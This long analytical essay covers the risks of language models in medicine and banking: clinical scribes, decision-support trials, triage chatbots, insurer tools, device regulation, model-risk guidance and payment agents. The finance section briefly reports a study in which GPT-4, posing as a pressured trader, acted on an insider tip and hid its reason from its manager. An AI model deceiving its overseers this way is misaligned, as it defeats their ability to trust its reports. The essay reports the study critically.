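Researchers have measured these dangers poorly. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested the system on data from another institution and only one analysed the risk to patients. Reported fabrication rates ran from 1.47% to 61.6%, a range too wide to help a hospital judge the product it is considering.

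*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* applied the severity scheme from Asgari and colleagues to AI-drafted discharge summaries at a 290-bed hospital in Japan. The reviewers found 19 fabrications, 10 of them major, and almost half concerned the patient's physical function, which the next therapist most needs to know about. They found only one omission, although omissions usually outnumber fabrications. This may be because the summaries followed a fixed format, or because omissions are harder for reviewers to find.

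### Advice to clinicians

The NOHARM benchmark measures what could happen if a doctor followed a model's advice as though it were complete. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They asked eight LLMs for appropriate and inappropriate recommendations on each case, and physicians merged and reviewed the suggestions. Three physicians then rated the benefit and harm of each of the 4,249 resulting actions. An error counted as severe only if all three gave it the highest severity rating.

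Twenty recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search the medical literature made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. The clinical tools did better than the general models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than that of any model.

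The scoring was strict about omissions, often counting an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing items concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The study also measured potential harms, since the cases were written and no patient received the advice. The benchmark is most useful for comparing products, but a buyer should still test the product its doctors will use. Typing the cases into a product by hand gave worse scores than sending them through the developer interface wherever the researchers had results from both.

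Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 US physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans modestly, but the physicians often left out the model's good recommendations and scored below the best models working alone. If they had adopted everything GPT-5.4 suggested, they would have outscored those models. Ignoring good advice is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept bad advice, which *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports in its title. Clinicians can make both mistakes.

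At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. Since February 2024, these officers have been able to get comments on their notes from an OpenAI model. Early on, Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice.

An independent panel then reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 115 of them (7.8%) contained an actively harmful recommendation. At that rate, Penda's audit would have had about a one in 3,000 chance of finding none in 100 cases. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap, so either the reviewers applied different standards or the tool had become worse in the meantime. A hospital that audits its own product may, in good faith,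 judge it safer than outsiders would.

According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), 46.2% of the harmful recommendations concerned inappropriate medication and 31.6% left out a critical possible diagnosis. The clinical officers put 67 of the 115 into the final record, but a follow-up review found no patient harmed as a result. In 118 encounters, the tool led the officers to remove all of the risk in their original notes. If the risks were equally serious, the tool removed more than it added. It would have removed many more if the officers had been better at telling good advice from bad.

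Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it checks every visit in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers have to read a red warning before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared visits with and without this version, 39,849 in total. Physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

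A randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), then measured whether patients recovered. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The two groups of officers were distributed differently across clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not establish a benefit.

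The results also do not quite establish that the tool was safe, although the paper concludes that it was. Reviewers attributed none of the six deaths and 27 hospital admissions to the tool. But serious events were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from a 70% fall in the odds of one to almost a doubling. The panel's review of 1,000 red warnings is better evidence about the advice. The panel judged 92% of the warnings safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of cases.

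Some individual patients did benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a heart murmur in an infant and credited the tool, saying she would have missed the murmur on any other day. A specialist confirmed a congenital defect. A study that measures treatment failure over 14 days, mostly in patients with feverish and infectious illnesses, might not detect such a case.

A study in Nigeria offers one explanation for better notes without clearly better outcomes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers wrote a plan for each patient, read an LLM's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and rated both versions without knowing which was which. These physicians found little or no improvement in the revised plans, although academic physicians who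 saw only the notes preferred them.

A model that reads a note can make the plan fit the note, but neither the model nor an academic who reviews the note afterwards can tell that the health worker forgot to ask about a symptom. In the Nigerian study, the health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Studies that grade documents, such as Korom and colleagues', are therefore likely to overstate how much patients gain. However, the Nigerian health workers knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, and they saw patients who would normally go to a physician.

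### Advice to patients

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice has no clinician to correct it, and the outcome depends on how the patient describes their symptoms as well as on what the model knows. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

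Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, that fell to between 66% and 73%, because people left out symptoms. Participants chose from an average of 2.2 suggestions, only a third of which were correct, and their final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without an LLM named a relevant condition more often, and the groups were about equally bad at judging urgency. In one example, two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

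These models date from 2024, and newer ones may produce better questions. The participants were also playing a role, and a person in real pain may describe it better or worse. Most important for assurance, neither exam-style benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted how people fared, so a developer has to test such a product with real people.

Newer products can misjudge how urgent a case is even when it is described well. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent test, published the following month. Clinicians wrote 60 cases and varied the circumstances of each in 16 ways. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the product rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more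 urgent than they were. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well. But Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reported that it advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

The two kinds of error harm different people. Suppose that 1,000 people consult the chatbot, of whom 20 have an emergency and 600 need no prompt care. At the error rates above, about 10 people with an emergency would wait too long, and 390 would seek care sooner than necessary and perhaps lengthen the queue for everyone else. A developer can reduce the first number by making the chatbot more cautious, but this will raise the second. The 960 responses all came from 60 cases, so the percentages are less precise than a sample of 960 would suggest.

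Other errors are bad advice. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four chatbots gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patients' questions. A person who would otherwise not have asked anyone may still be better off with the chatbot, but none of these studies measured that.

### Insurance and administrative decisions

An insurer may use a model when deciding whether a patient's file supports a request for treatment. Suppose its policy pays for a knee scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy. The patient has done the six weeks, but the only evidence is a scanned letter, and the model's summary omits the letter. A reviewer relying on the summary concludes that the patient hasn't met the requirement and refuses the request. The patient's medical record contains no error, so the treating doctor has nothing to correct and may not learn why the insurer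 refused. The delay harms the patient, and patients who don't appeal may never get the scan.

Administrative errors inside a hospital can also harm patients. If a model sorts referral letters by urgency and overlooks a mention of weight loss, it may put a patient with cancer on the routine list, where they wait three months for an appointment instead of two weeks. Nothing on the hospital's screen distinguishes this patient from the others on that list.

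US rules mostly address wrongful automated denials of coverage by requiring human decisions. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal programme for older people, must consider each patient's circumstances and can't deny coverage on an algorithm's output alone. A California law that took effect in January 2025 allows only licensed professionals to deny coverage on medical grounds. A pilot that Medicare began in six states in January 2026 lets technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, but a clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse requests.

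Having a person make the decision protects the patient with the knee injury only if that person opens the file. Insurers could let a model approve clear cases and require a reviewer to read the full file before each refusal. Patients would get many answers faster, and an omission could then more easily cause a wrong approval, which costs money, than a wrong refusal. There is much less public evidence on how often either error happens than there is on scribes' errors, because insurers hold the files.

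### When software counts as a medical device

Whether a regulator examines one of these products before launch usually depends on whether it is a medical device. That depends mainly on what its maker says it is for (its "intended purpose") and much less on the technology. The same model may draft appointment letters in one product and recommend chemotherapy in another.

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

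1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or with general medical knowledge.
3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on it.

In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued new guidance on how it interprets these conditions. The guidance is somewhat more permissive than the previous version. Software that offers only one recommendation used to count as a device, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

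AI scribes, which record what doctor and patient said, resemble clerical software, and US vendors sell them without FDA review. NHS England is stricter. In its guidance on scribes, it treats plain transcription as low risk but says that a product that uses generative AI to summarise is likely to be a medical device. This seems right for products that leave things out, since omissions were the most common major error in the Tortus tests. Each feature the vendor adds also brings a scribe closer to being a medical device, and one that suggests a diagnosis the doctor did not mention goes beyond note-taking.

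A summariser that lists a patient's past illnesses by date only organises the record. If it also ranks possible diagnoses for today's symptoms, it gives advice. In the US it may still be exempt from device rules if the doctor can see the test results and guidelines behind each suggestion. It is debatable whether this is enough for an LLM. The doctor can check the evidence the tool cites, but the model also generates the explanation, which may not describe how it arrived at the ranking. In an emergency department the doctor may have no time to check anything, and the tool then fails the fourth condition for exemption. In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, which requires an outside assessment.

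A general chatbot that answers a patient's question about chest pain tends not to count as a medical device in the US, because its maker does not sell it for diagnosis and usually says so in its terms. The US exclusion from device regulation doesn't cover software that advises patients, but a chatbot that isn't a device doesn't need the exclusion. Oddly, software that advises a cardiologist has to meet four conditions to be excluded, while software that gives the patient the same advice may have to meet none. The argument that a chatbot is not a device is harder to sustain for a product with "Health" in its name, even though OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment.

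Australia's regulator looks more closely at how people use the product. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) reports that the regulator has said a general-purpose AI system used for a medical purpose may be a medical device. Developers would then have to stop people from seeking health advice or show that the advice is safe. Both are difficult. For example, a chatbot that refused every question about chest pain would not tell someone who needed an ambulance to call one.

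### Who checks what

| Check | What it covers | Who examines the evidence before launch |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | Software that counts as a device and is not exempt from review | The FDA |
| EU device law | Software with a medical purpose | An outside "notified body" for class IIa and above; the manufacturer alone for most of class I |
| UK clinical safety standards | Health software used in the NHS in England | Clinical safety officers at the vendor and at the hospital |
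| Joint Commission guidance | How US hospitals choose, test and monitor AI | The hospital itself |
| State pilots, such as Utah's | Services that need an exemption from state rules | The state office that grants it |

The FDA also has a procedure for software that will change after approval. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a company that controls its own model. A company that rents one can plan for the changes it knows about, but its supplier may alter the model in ways the plan does not cover. Each change needs to be tested because its description may not reveal its effects. The extraction step that Asgari and colleagues tried, for example, increased major fabrications sixfold, which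 no one would have expected from a description of it.

England has two clinical safety standards, one for the manufacturer and one for the organisation that uses the product. Both must appoint a clinician as safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case. A hospital can't simply adopt the manufacturer's safety case, because it has hazards of its own, such as a noisy clinic or an out-of-date medicines list. However, no national body has to approve either safety case, so their quality depends on people whose employers want the product to go live. The EU's AI Act will add duties for some medical AI, though lawmakers have postponed them.

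In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued guidance on AI. They recommend that hospitals set up governance, test products locally, monitor their quality and report safety events confidentially. Hospitals can ignore the guidance without losing accreditation. Utah's pilot involves much closer supervision, but it covers only one company's acne prescriptions.

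Much of the useful checking therefore happens inside hospitals and clinics. Taylor and colleagues' survey took physicians a median of 38 seconds per note, but most completed fewer than the 20 they had agreed to. Before launch, Penda's staff found problems that no test of the model would have revealed. In one version, the advice arrived after the officer had explained the plan to the patient, which made the plan awkward to change. In another, dismissing a red warning triggered a new check of a half-written note, which produced another warning, and so on.

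Several uses reach patients without any outside body having reviewed them:

- US scribes that only draft notes
- decision support that meets the four US conditions, which the vendor judges for itself
- summarisers that a hospital builds for its own staff
- general chatbots, whether a patient or a doctor is asking
- insurers' and hospitals' administrative tools

Regulators and courts can act after a product harms someone, but most of the errors described above leave little trace. If a patient has a drug reaction because a summary omitted an earlier one, the case will appear in the statistics, if at all, only as a drug reaction.

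### The "alignment plausibility" proposal

In July 2026, Williams, Zannone and Mateen proposed that regulators could require a new kind of evidence for LLM products, a reasoned case that the product's values, training and supervision are consistent with good outcomes for patients. The equivalent for a new treatment is what regulators call biological plausibility. Besides trial results, the developer explains why the treatment should work, for example by showing that a sensor measures light absorption that tracks blood flow.

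The case has three levels, modelled on how society supervises therapists:

1. **Values.** The developer writes down how the product should behave, in clinical terms. "Be helpful" is too vague. A therapy chatbot needs to know, for instance, that it should gently challenge a distorted belief instead of agreeing with it.
2. **Training.** The developer shows that it trained the model towards those values and measured the effect at each stage.
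3. **Oversight.** Someone monitors conversations over weeks and months for signs of harm, with a way to report problems and correct the first two levels.

The third level is the most valuable part because it addresses harm that builds up over many conversations. A person who talks to a chatbot every night may gradually withdraw from friends, even if no single reply would look wrong to a filter or an examiner. Single-answer tests such as NOHARM and the ChatGPT Health cases can't detect this. The paper connects the proposal to safety cases, which are arguments that a system is incapable of harm, that controls prevent the harm, or that the system can be trusted even without those controls. According to the paper, a therapy chatbot needs the last kind, because it can give harmful replies and filters miss slow damage.

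Williams and colleagues concede that the science of measuring alignment is far less developed than physiology. They see this as a reason to adopt the standard now, so that developers have a target. They leave the choice of measures largely to the developer, although regulators could set minimum expectations. This makes the standard adaptable, but a developer could choose the measures on which its product looks best.

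A bigger problem is their claim that the three levels together are enough to justify trust. Many treatments with a convincing biological mechanism have failed in trials. Penda's tool had a sensible purpose, careful design and close supervision, and reviewers found that it improved the notes, yet the trial that Mateen himself helped run did not show that patients did better. Plausibility is a reason to run a trial and can help explain the result, but it can't replace the trial.

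The proposal fits some uses much better than others. Few of the failures in scribes and summaries come from bad values. A model that records a spouse's medication as the patient's has misread the conversation, and a clinical constitution would not have prevented the error. A hospital that buys a scribe built on another company's model would also struggle with the second level, because neither the hospital nor the scribe's vendor can inspect how that company trained the model.

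### Whether healthcare needs more requirements

The argument against new requirements is that they could delay tools for patients who currently get poor care or none. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in richer countries, and the model behind Penda's tool cost about four US cents per patient. Wu and colleagues found that inaction risked severe harm more often than any model they tested. If a regulator delays a tool that would have prevented errors, the patients affected never find out, whereas a patient harmed by a tool may appear in the news. Doctors and patients would also turn to general chatbots during the delay, and these are checked less than purpose-built products.

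All this is persuasive against treating every tool as dangerous until proven otherwise. But a fair comparison has to use whatever the patient would otherwise have had, which is rarely nothing. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the alternative was mostly a search engine, and people who used it were better at identifying conditions than those with an LLM. At Penda, it was a trained clinical officer with good guidelines. The answer may therefore differ between Nairobi and Boston.

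Cost is a stronger objection to some requirements than to others. If a regulator required proof that a tool like Penda's lowers treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that effect would need about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as the Kenyan trial had. It would need even more because patients treated by the same officer tend to have similar results. The supplier would probably have replaced the model before the trial finished. Requiring such a trial for every version would keep nearly all products off the market, including good ones.

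It is far cheaper to check a few hundred outputs before launch, against the recording or the patient as well as the finished note. It is also far cheaper to check the work of staff without the tool in the same way, and to repeat both checks after an update. A US hospital can buy an AI scribe today that nobody has checked like this. These checks would miss rare errors, but Penda could have learned from them in early 2024 that its tool gave harmful advice in roughly one visit in 13, provided that the people checking did not work for Penda.

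## Financial harms and the supervision of banks' models

Large banks already employ people to look for faults in models their colleagues built, a practice called model risk management. It developed around statistical models that price loans and estimate losses. These models produce numbers, such as a 2% chance of default, that the bank can later compare with what happened. Language models mostly produce text, and in April 2026 US regulators left language models out of their guidance on model risk management. How much this omission matters depends on how LLMs cause losses and how many of those losses existing checks would catch.

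### Wrong answers to customers

Suppose a customer asks her bank's assistant whether she can repay her mortgage early without a charge. The bank dropped the charge for new mortgages last year, but her older contract sets it at 3%. The assistant finds the current product page and tells her there is no charge. She repays £200,000 and receives a bill for £6,000. The model read the page correctly, but the page did not apply to her mortgage. The answer would have passed a test made up of general questions about the bank's products, so testers have to pair each question with a particular customer's contract.

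The assistant will probably give the same wrong answer to other customers with older contracts. This increases the damage but also makes it easier to repair, because the bank can search its transcripts for the question and compensate everyone who got the wrong answer. The bank could hardly do this for wrong answers that hundreds of branch staff gave in person.

A correct page elsewhere on its website may not protect a bank whose chatbot misinforms a customer. Air Canada tried that defence after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning, that a company is responsible for everything on its website, would also apply to a bank.

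### Credit refusals

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, at least on request. This is easy with a conventional scorecard, because the lender can see how many points the applicant lost on each item. An LLM provides no such breakdown, and the reason it generates for a low score may have had no effect on the score.

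The bank can test the reason an LLM gives for a low credit score by changing the application and scoring it again. Suppose the LLM scores an application at 580, below the cut-off of 620, and gives a short employment history as the reason. If the bank changes one year of employment to ten and the score barely moves, the stated reason was false. If deleting a note about an old overdraft raises the score to 640, the overdraft was a main reason. The bank needs to run each version several times, because scores can vary between identical runs. It could not test a human loan officer this way, because the officer would remember the application.

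*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method to look for discrimination. The LLMs received real mortgage applications with the applicant's race assigned at random. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. An instruction to avoid bias removed most of that gap. The models tested are now old, and a lender would not normally state an applicant's race, although names and addresses can reveal it. A bank that relies on such an instruction has to repeat the test whenever someone edits the instructions.

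### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

Banks screen payments automatically, and analysts investigate the alerts. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its screening flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the legitimate ones, so analysts receive 900 real alerts and about 50,000 false ones. A false alert can freeze an account when its owner has to pay the rent.

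The bank might have an LLM read the alerts first and dismiss those that look harmless. If it dismisses 80% of the false alerts and 5% of the real ones, analysts receive about 10,900 alerts instead of 50,900, but they never see 45 of the frauds. The bank can still stop more fraud if analysts judge alerts more accurately when they have fewer to read. If overloaded analysts used to recognise 80% of the real alerts, they stopped 720 frauds a month. With the LLM, they would stop 812 if they recognised 95% of the remaining 855, but only 684 if they still recognised 80%.

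The bank has to investigate a sample of the dismissed alerts to find out what the LLM misses. Only about one in 890 of them is a real fraud, so a sample of 1,000 would contain none about a third of the time. Customers who lose money usually complain, which gives the bank a second source of evidence. Money laundering has no victim who would complain to the bank, and the police seldom tell a bank what resulted from its reports, so a bank could use an LLM to dismiss laundering alerts for years without learning how many real cases the LLM had missed.

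Criminals also change their methods, so a fraud filter that passed its tests in January may perform worse by June even if nobody has changed it. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes a warning from the OCC, the US supervisor of national banks, that AI can make fraud easier and cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. The OCC also pointed to better defensive tools.

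### Payments by agents

Suppose a customer tells her AI agent to pay the builder when her kitchen is finished. The builder emails an invoice marked "work complete", and the agent pays £8,000 even though the kitchen is only half finished. The agent stayed within its permissions, but the customer did not want this payment. Refund rules often depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, and the two sides could argue about that for months.

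At its meeting on November 19, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the stability of the UK financial system, considered recent launches of consumer agents in other countries (*Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026). It noted that some banks had restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. The committee called for clear limits on what customers delegate to agents, and for rapid answers about who is accountable, who bears the loss and how customers get redress.

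It also called for traceability, the ability to identify which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions. If an agent logs in with the customer's own password, the bank can't tell the agent's actions from the customer's. If the agent has its own credentials, with a list of approved payees and a limit of £500, the bank can trace each payment and cap the loss, whatever caused the mistake.

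Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central banking conference in June 2026 that relying on human approval for every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Her argument is convincing for small, frequent payments, but less so for the builder's £8,000, which the customer would surely have taken ten seconds to approve.

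An agent can also break a rule it has been given. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated firm that badly needed profits, and gave it an insider's tip. In most runs it traded on the tip and hid the real reason from its manager. This is a good reason for a bank to check an agent's trades against independent records instead of relying on its explanation. But one invented scenario with an old model is poor evidence of how often today's agents would do this.

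### When many agents react alike

Agents can destabilise a bank even when each one does what its owner wants. Suppose a bank holds £10 billion of deposits and agents manage a fifth of them, instructed to move the money to any bank that pays half a percentage point more. If a competitor raises its rate by that much, £2 billion could leave within an hour. The Bank of England's committee was concerned that agents responding in the same way to information or incentives could speed up deposit movements like this, leaving firms and authorities less time to respond.

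People can also withdraw money quickly without AI agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank took out $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day in March 2023. Agents would add withdrawals for customers who normally don't hear the news or never get round to moving their money.

In markets, a shared model can make it much more likely that many funds sell at once. Suppose 100 funds each have a 10% chance of selling after a certain piece of news. If they decide independently, the chance that 30 or more sell is about one in 40 million. If 50 of them use the same model and it gives them all the same answer, the chance is 10%. Real funds fall somewhere in between, because their instructions and data differ. Human traders don't decide independently either, since they read the same news and watch one another.

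The best-known experiment on herding by LLMs was fairly reassuring, because the models followed the crowd less than people did. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory studies in which people trade one after another. Each trader has a private hint about an asset's value and can see the earlier trades. The LLMs relied mostly on their own hints, but explicit guidance to seek maximum profit could make them herd when following others was profitable.

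This is reassuring about bubbles, in which people buy because others are buying, but it is weaker evidence about the 50 funds because each LLM in the experiment had its own private hint. Funds that use the same model and read the same news may have little private information to make them disagree. A more relevant test would be to give identical news to agents built on different models, with different instructions, and count how often they trade in the same direction.

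Breeden said in a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026 that the Bank of England would test for herding that could amplify selloffs (Insurance Journal, 2026). In November, the Bank's committee still judged that agents appeared to be used only to a limited extent in systemically important functions. This fits the Bank's survey, in which few firms let agents trade or make payments. The committee wants safeguards for the whole system as well as controls inside each firm. Firms' own controls are unlikely to stop a selloff in which each trade looks sensible on its own, and an exchange that can halt trading is better placed to stop it.

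### How a bank checks a model

The US routine for checking banks' models dates from the *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly in 2011. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to predict which borrowers will default and an LLM to read their applications.

The bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. The loan-default model needs one entry. The LLM may serve forty departments, each with its own instructions, so a single entry would be almost useless and the bank has to list each use separately. The bank also needs a way to spot LLMs that arrive in an update to software it already owns.

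Reviewers then assess conceptual soundness, or whether the design suits the model's purpose. They can ask the developers of the loan-default model why they included debt relative to income and what data supported that choice. With a rented LLM, the supplier usually keeps the training data and much of the design secret, and nobody can fully explain how the model reaches a particular answer. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 replacement guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, accepts that comparing a model with others may be more practical than examining its theory. Reviewers can also examine the system around the LLM, including its instructions and the documents it retrieves.

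Validation is the overall judgment of whether a model performs as expected, and it normally comes before first use. Much of it consists of testing the model on data that was not used to build it, preferably from a later period. Such data is hard to find for an LLM. If a bank gives an LLM company reports from 2023 and asks which firms would fail, the training data may already include news of the bankruptcies, in which case a high score would measure memory rather than the ability to predict. The bank has to use events from after the training data ends, and for a new model there are few of those.

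In outcomes analysis, the bank compares a model's outputs with what happened. If a model that predicts loan defaults gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default, and 35 would be a clear warning that the model underestimates the risk. A language model's summary of a loan file makes no prediction that the bank can check this way, so someone has to read the file and grade the summary, and graders disagree. With any model, the bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

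Monitoring continues after launch. A statistical model normally stays the same while the economy changes, but a rented LLM can also be changed by its supplier. If the share of applications that the LLM marks as risky jumps from 10% to 15%, either the applicants or the model may have changed. Running the LLM regularly on a fixed set of old applications would show whether the model had changed.

Independent challenge, which the guidance calls "effective challenge", applies at every step. According to the 2011 guidance, it depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives, and one who can't delay the launch has no influence. LLMs mainly make it harder to find competent reviewers, because experts in credit statistics may know little about prompt injection. They also make it harder for reviews to keep up with changes.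 The 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year, but a department can rewrite its LLM's instructions in an afternoon.

This routine would probably catch the false reasons for credit refusals described above and, if the bank samples dismissed alerts, the drop in fraud detection. It might catch the mortgage answer if testers used real contracts. It is poorly suited to a market selloff because each bank validates only its own models. The 2026 guidance mentions aggregate risk, including reliance on common assumptions and data, but only across one bank's models.

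### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

The 2011 guidance was never formally binding. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that banks could not be sure of this in practice, because it tied many provisions to "supervisory expectations". The guidance also specified that boards or their delegates should review model policies every year, and that banks buying a model should get evidence of how the vendor had developed it and plan for disruption at the vendor.

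On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their earlier guidance on model management with looser guidance. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance sets no schedule for validation and states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks the law or is unsafe. It also no longer explicitly calls for contingency plans for vendors' models. The timing of this omission is odd because banks now rent LLMs that they can't inspect or easily replace.

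The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring. The new guidance covers conventional models for both purposes in general terms.

The new guidance defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The word "complex" is new, and the definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that don't use such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them through their ordinary risk management.

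### One loan file, several answers

An LLM that summarises a loan file for an officer produces text, so it isn't a model under either the 2011 definition or the current one. However, the 2011 guidance said in a note that qualitative approaches outside its scope should also have rigorous controls.

If the same LLM reads the file and gives the applicant a score of 580, its output is quantitative. The 2011 definition allowed qualitative inputs, even expert judgment, as long as the output was a number, so the LLM would very probably have counted as a model. It also seems to fit the main text of the 2026 definition, but the footnote excludes it because it is generative. A conventional regression that produces the same score from the same data is still covered, even though the bank understands it better than the LLM.

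Mixed systems are harder to classify. If an LLM extracts income from payslips for a conventional scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model. It also treats input quality as part of that model's risk, so a diligent reviewer would test the extraction too. A bank might also adapt a language model to output only a probability of default. The guidance doesn't define "generative", so the bank could argue that this model is covered or that it isn't.

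A summary of a loan application can matter as much as a score. If it leaves out the applicant's second job, the loan officer may refuse a loan that the applicant could easily repay. A definition based on the consequences of an output, rather than its form, would cover this case.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's framework for examiners, published in November 2026, starts from consequences. Like other recent US government documents, it uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, including simple systems. It groups sixteen components under six pillars, and two of the components appear twice.

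| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human in or on the loop; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
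| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human in or on the loop; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether critical work continues after a failure | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

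Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's components. Under "purpose", a bank may document a system's intended and excluded uses, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. Under "cybersecurity", examiners may treat an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. The resilience component covers outside agents that reach the bank through the bank's own channels, such as an agent that pays a builder on a customer's behalf.

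Some of the framework's components directly address the strains on the older routine. The model risk management component suggests adapting the scope, frequency and independence of checks to systems whose answers vary and whose suppliers update them continuously. The monitoring component covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. That is sensible, but rare events remain just as hard to detect in a sample.

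The framework also includes illustrative risk tiers. The relevant factors include consequences, human oversight, the "transfer of agency" (how much of the decision the bank has handed over), whether the bank can reverse an action, how sensitive the data are, what the system has permission to do and which other systems depend on it.

A system that summarises loan files for internal use would seem to belong in a low risk tier, and an agent that can freeze accounts in a high one. A system that recommends refusing a loan is harder to classify. The loan officer formally makes the decision, but if the officer accepts 99% of the recommendations without opening the file, the bank has handed most of the decision to the system. A bank that classifies the system by who formally decides will put it in too low a tier. The bank should check how often officers disagree with the system and whether they notice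 errors planted as a test.

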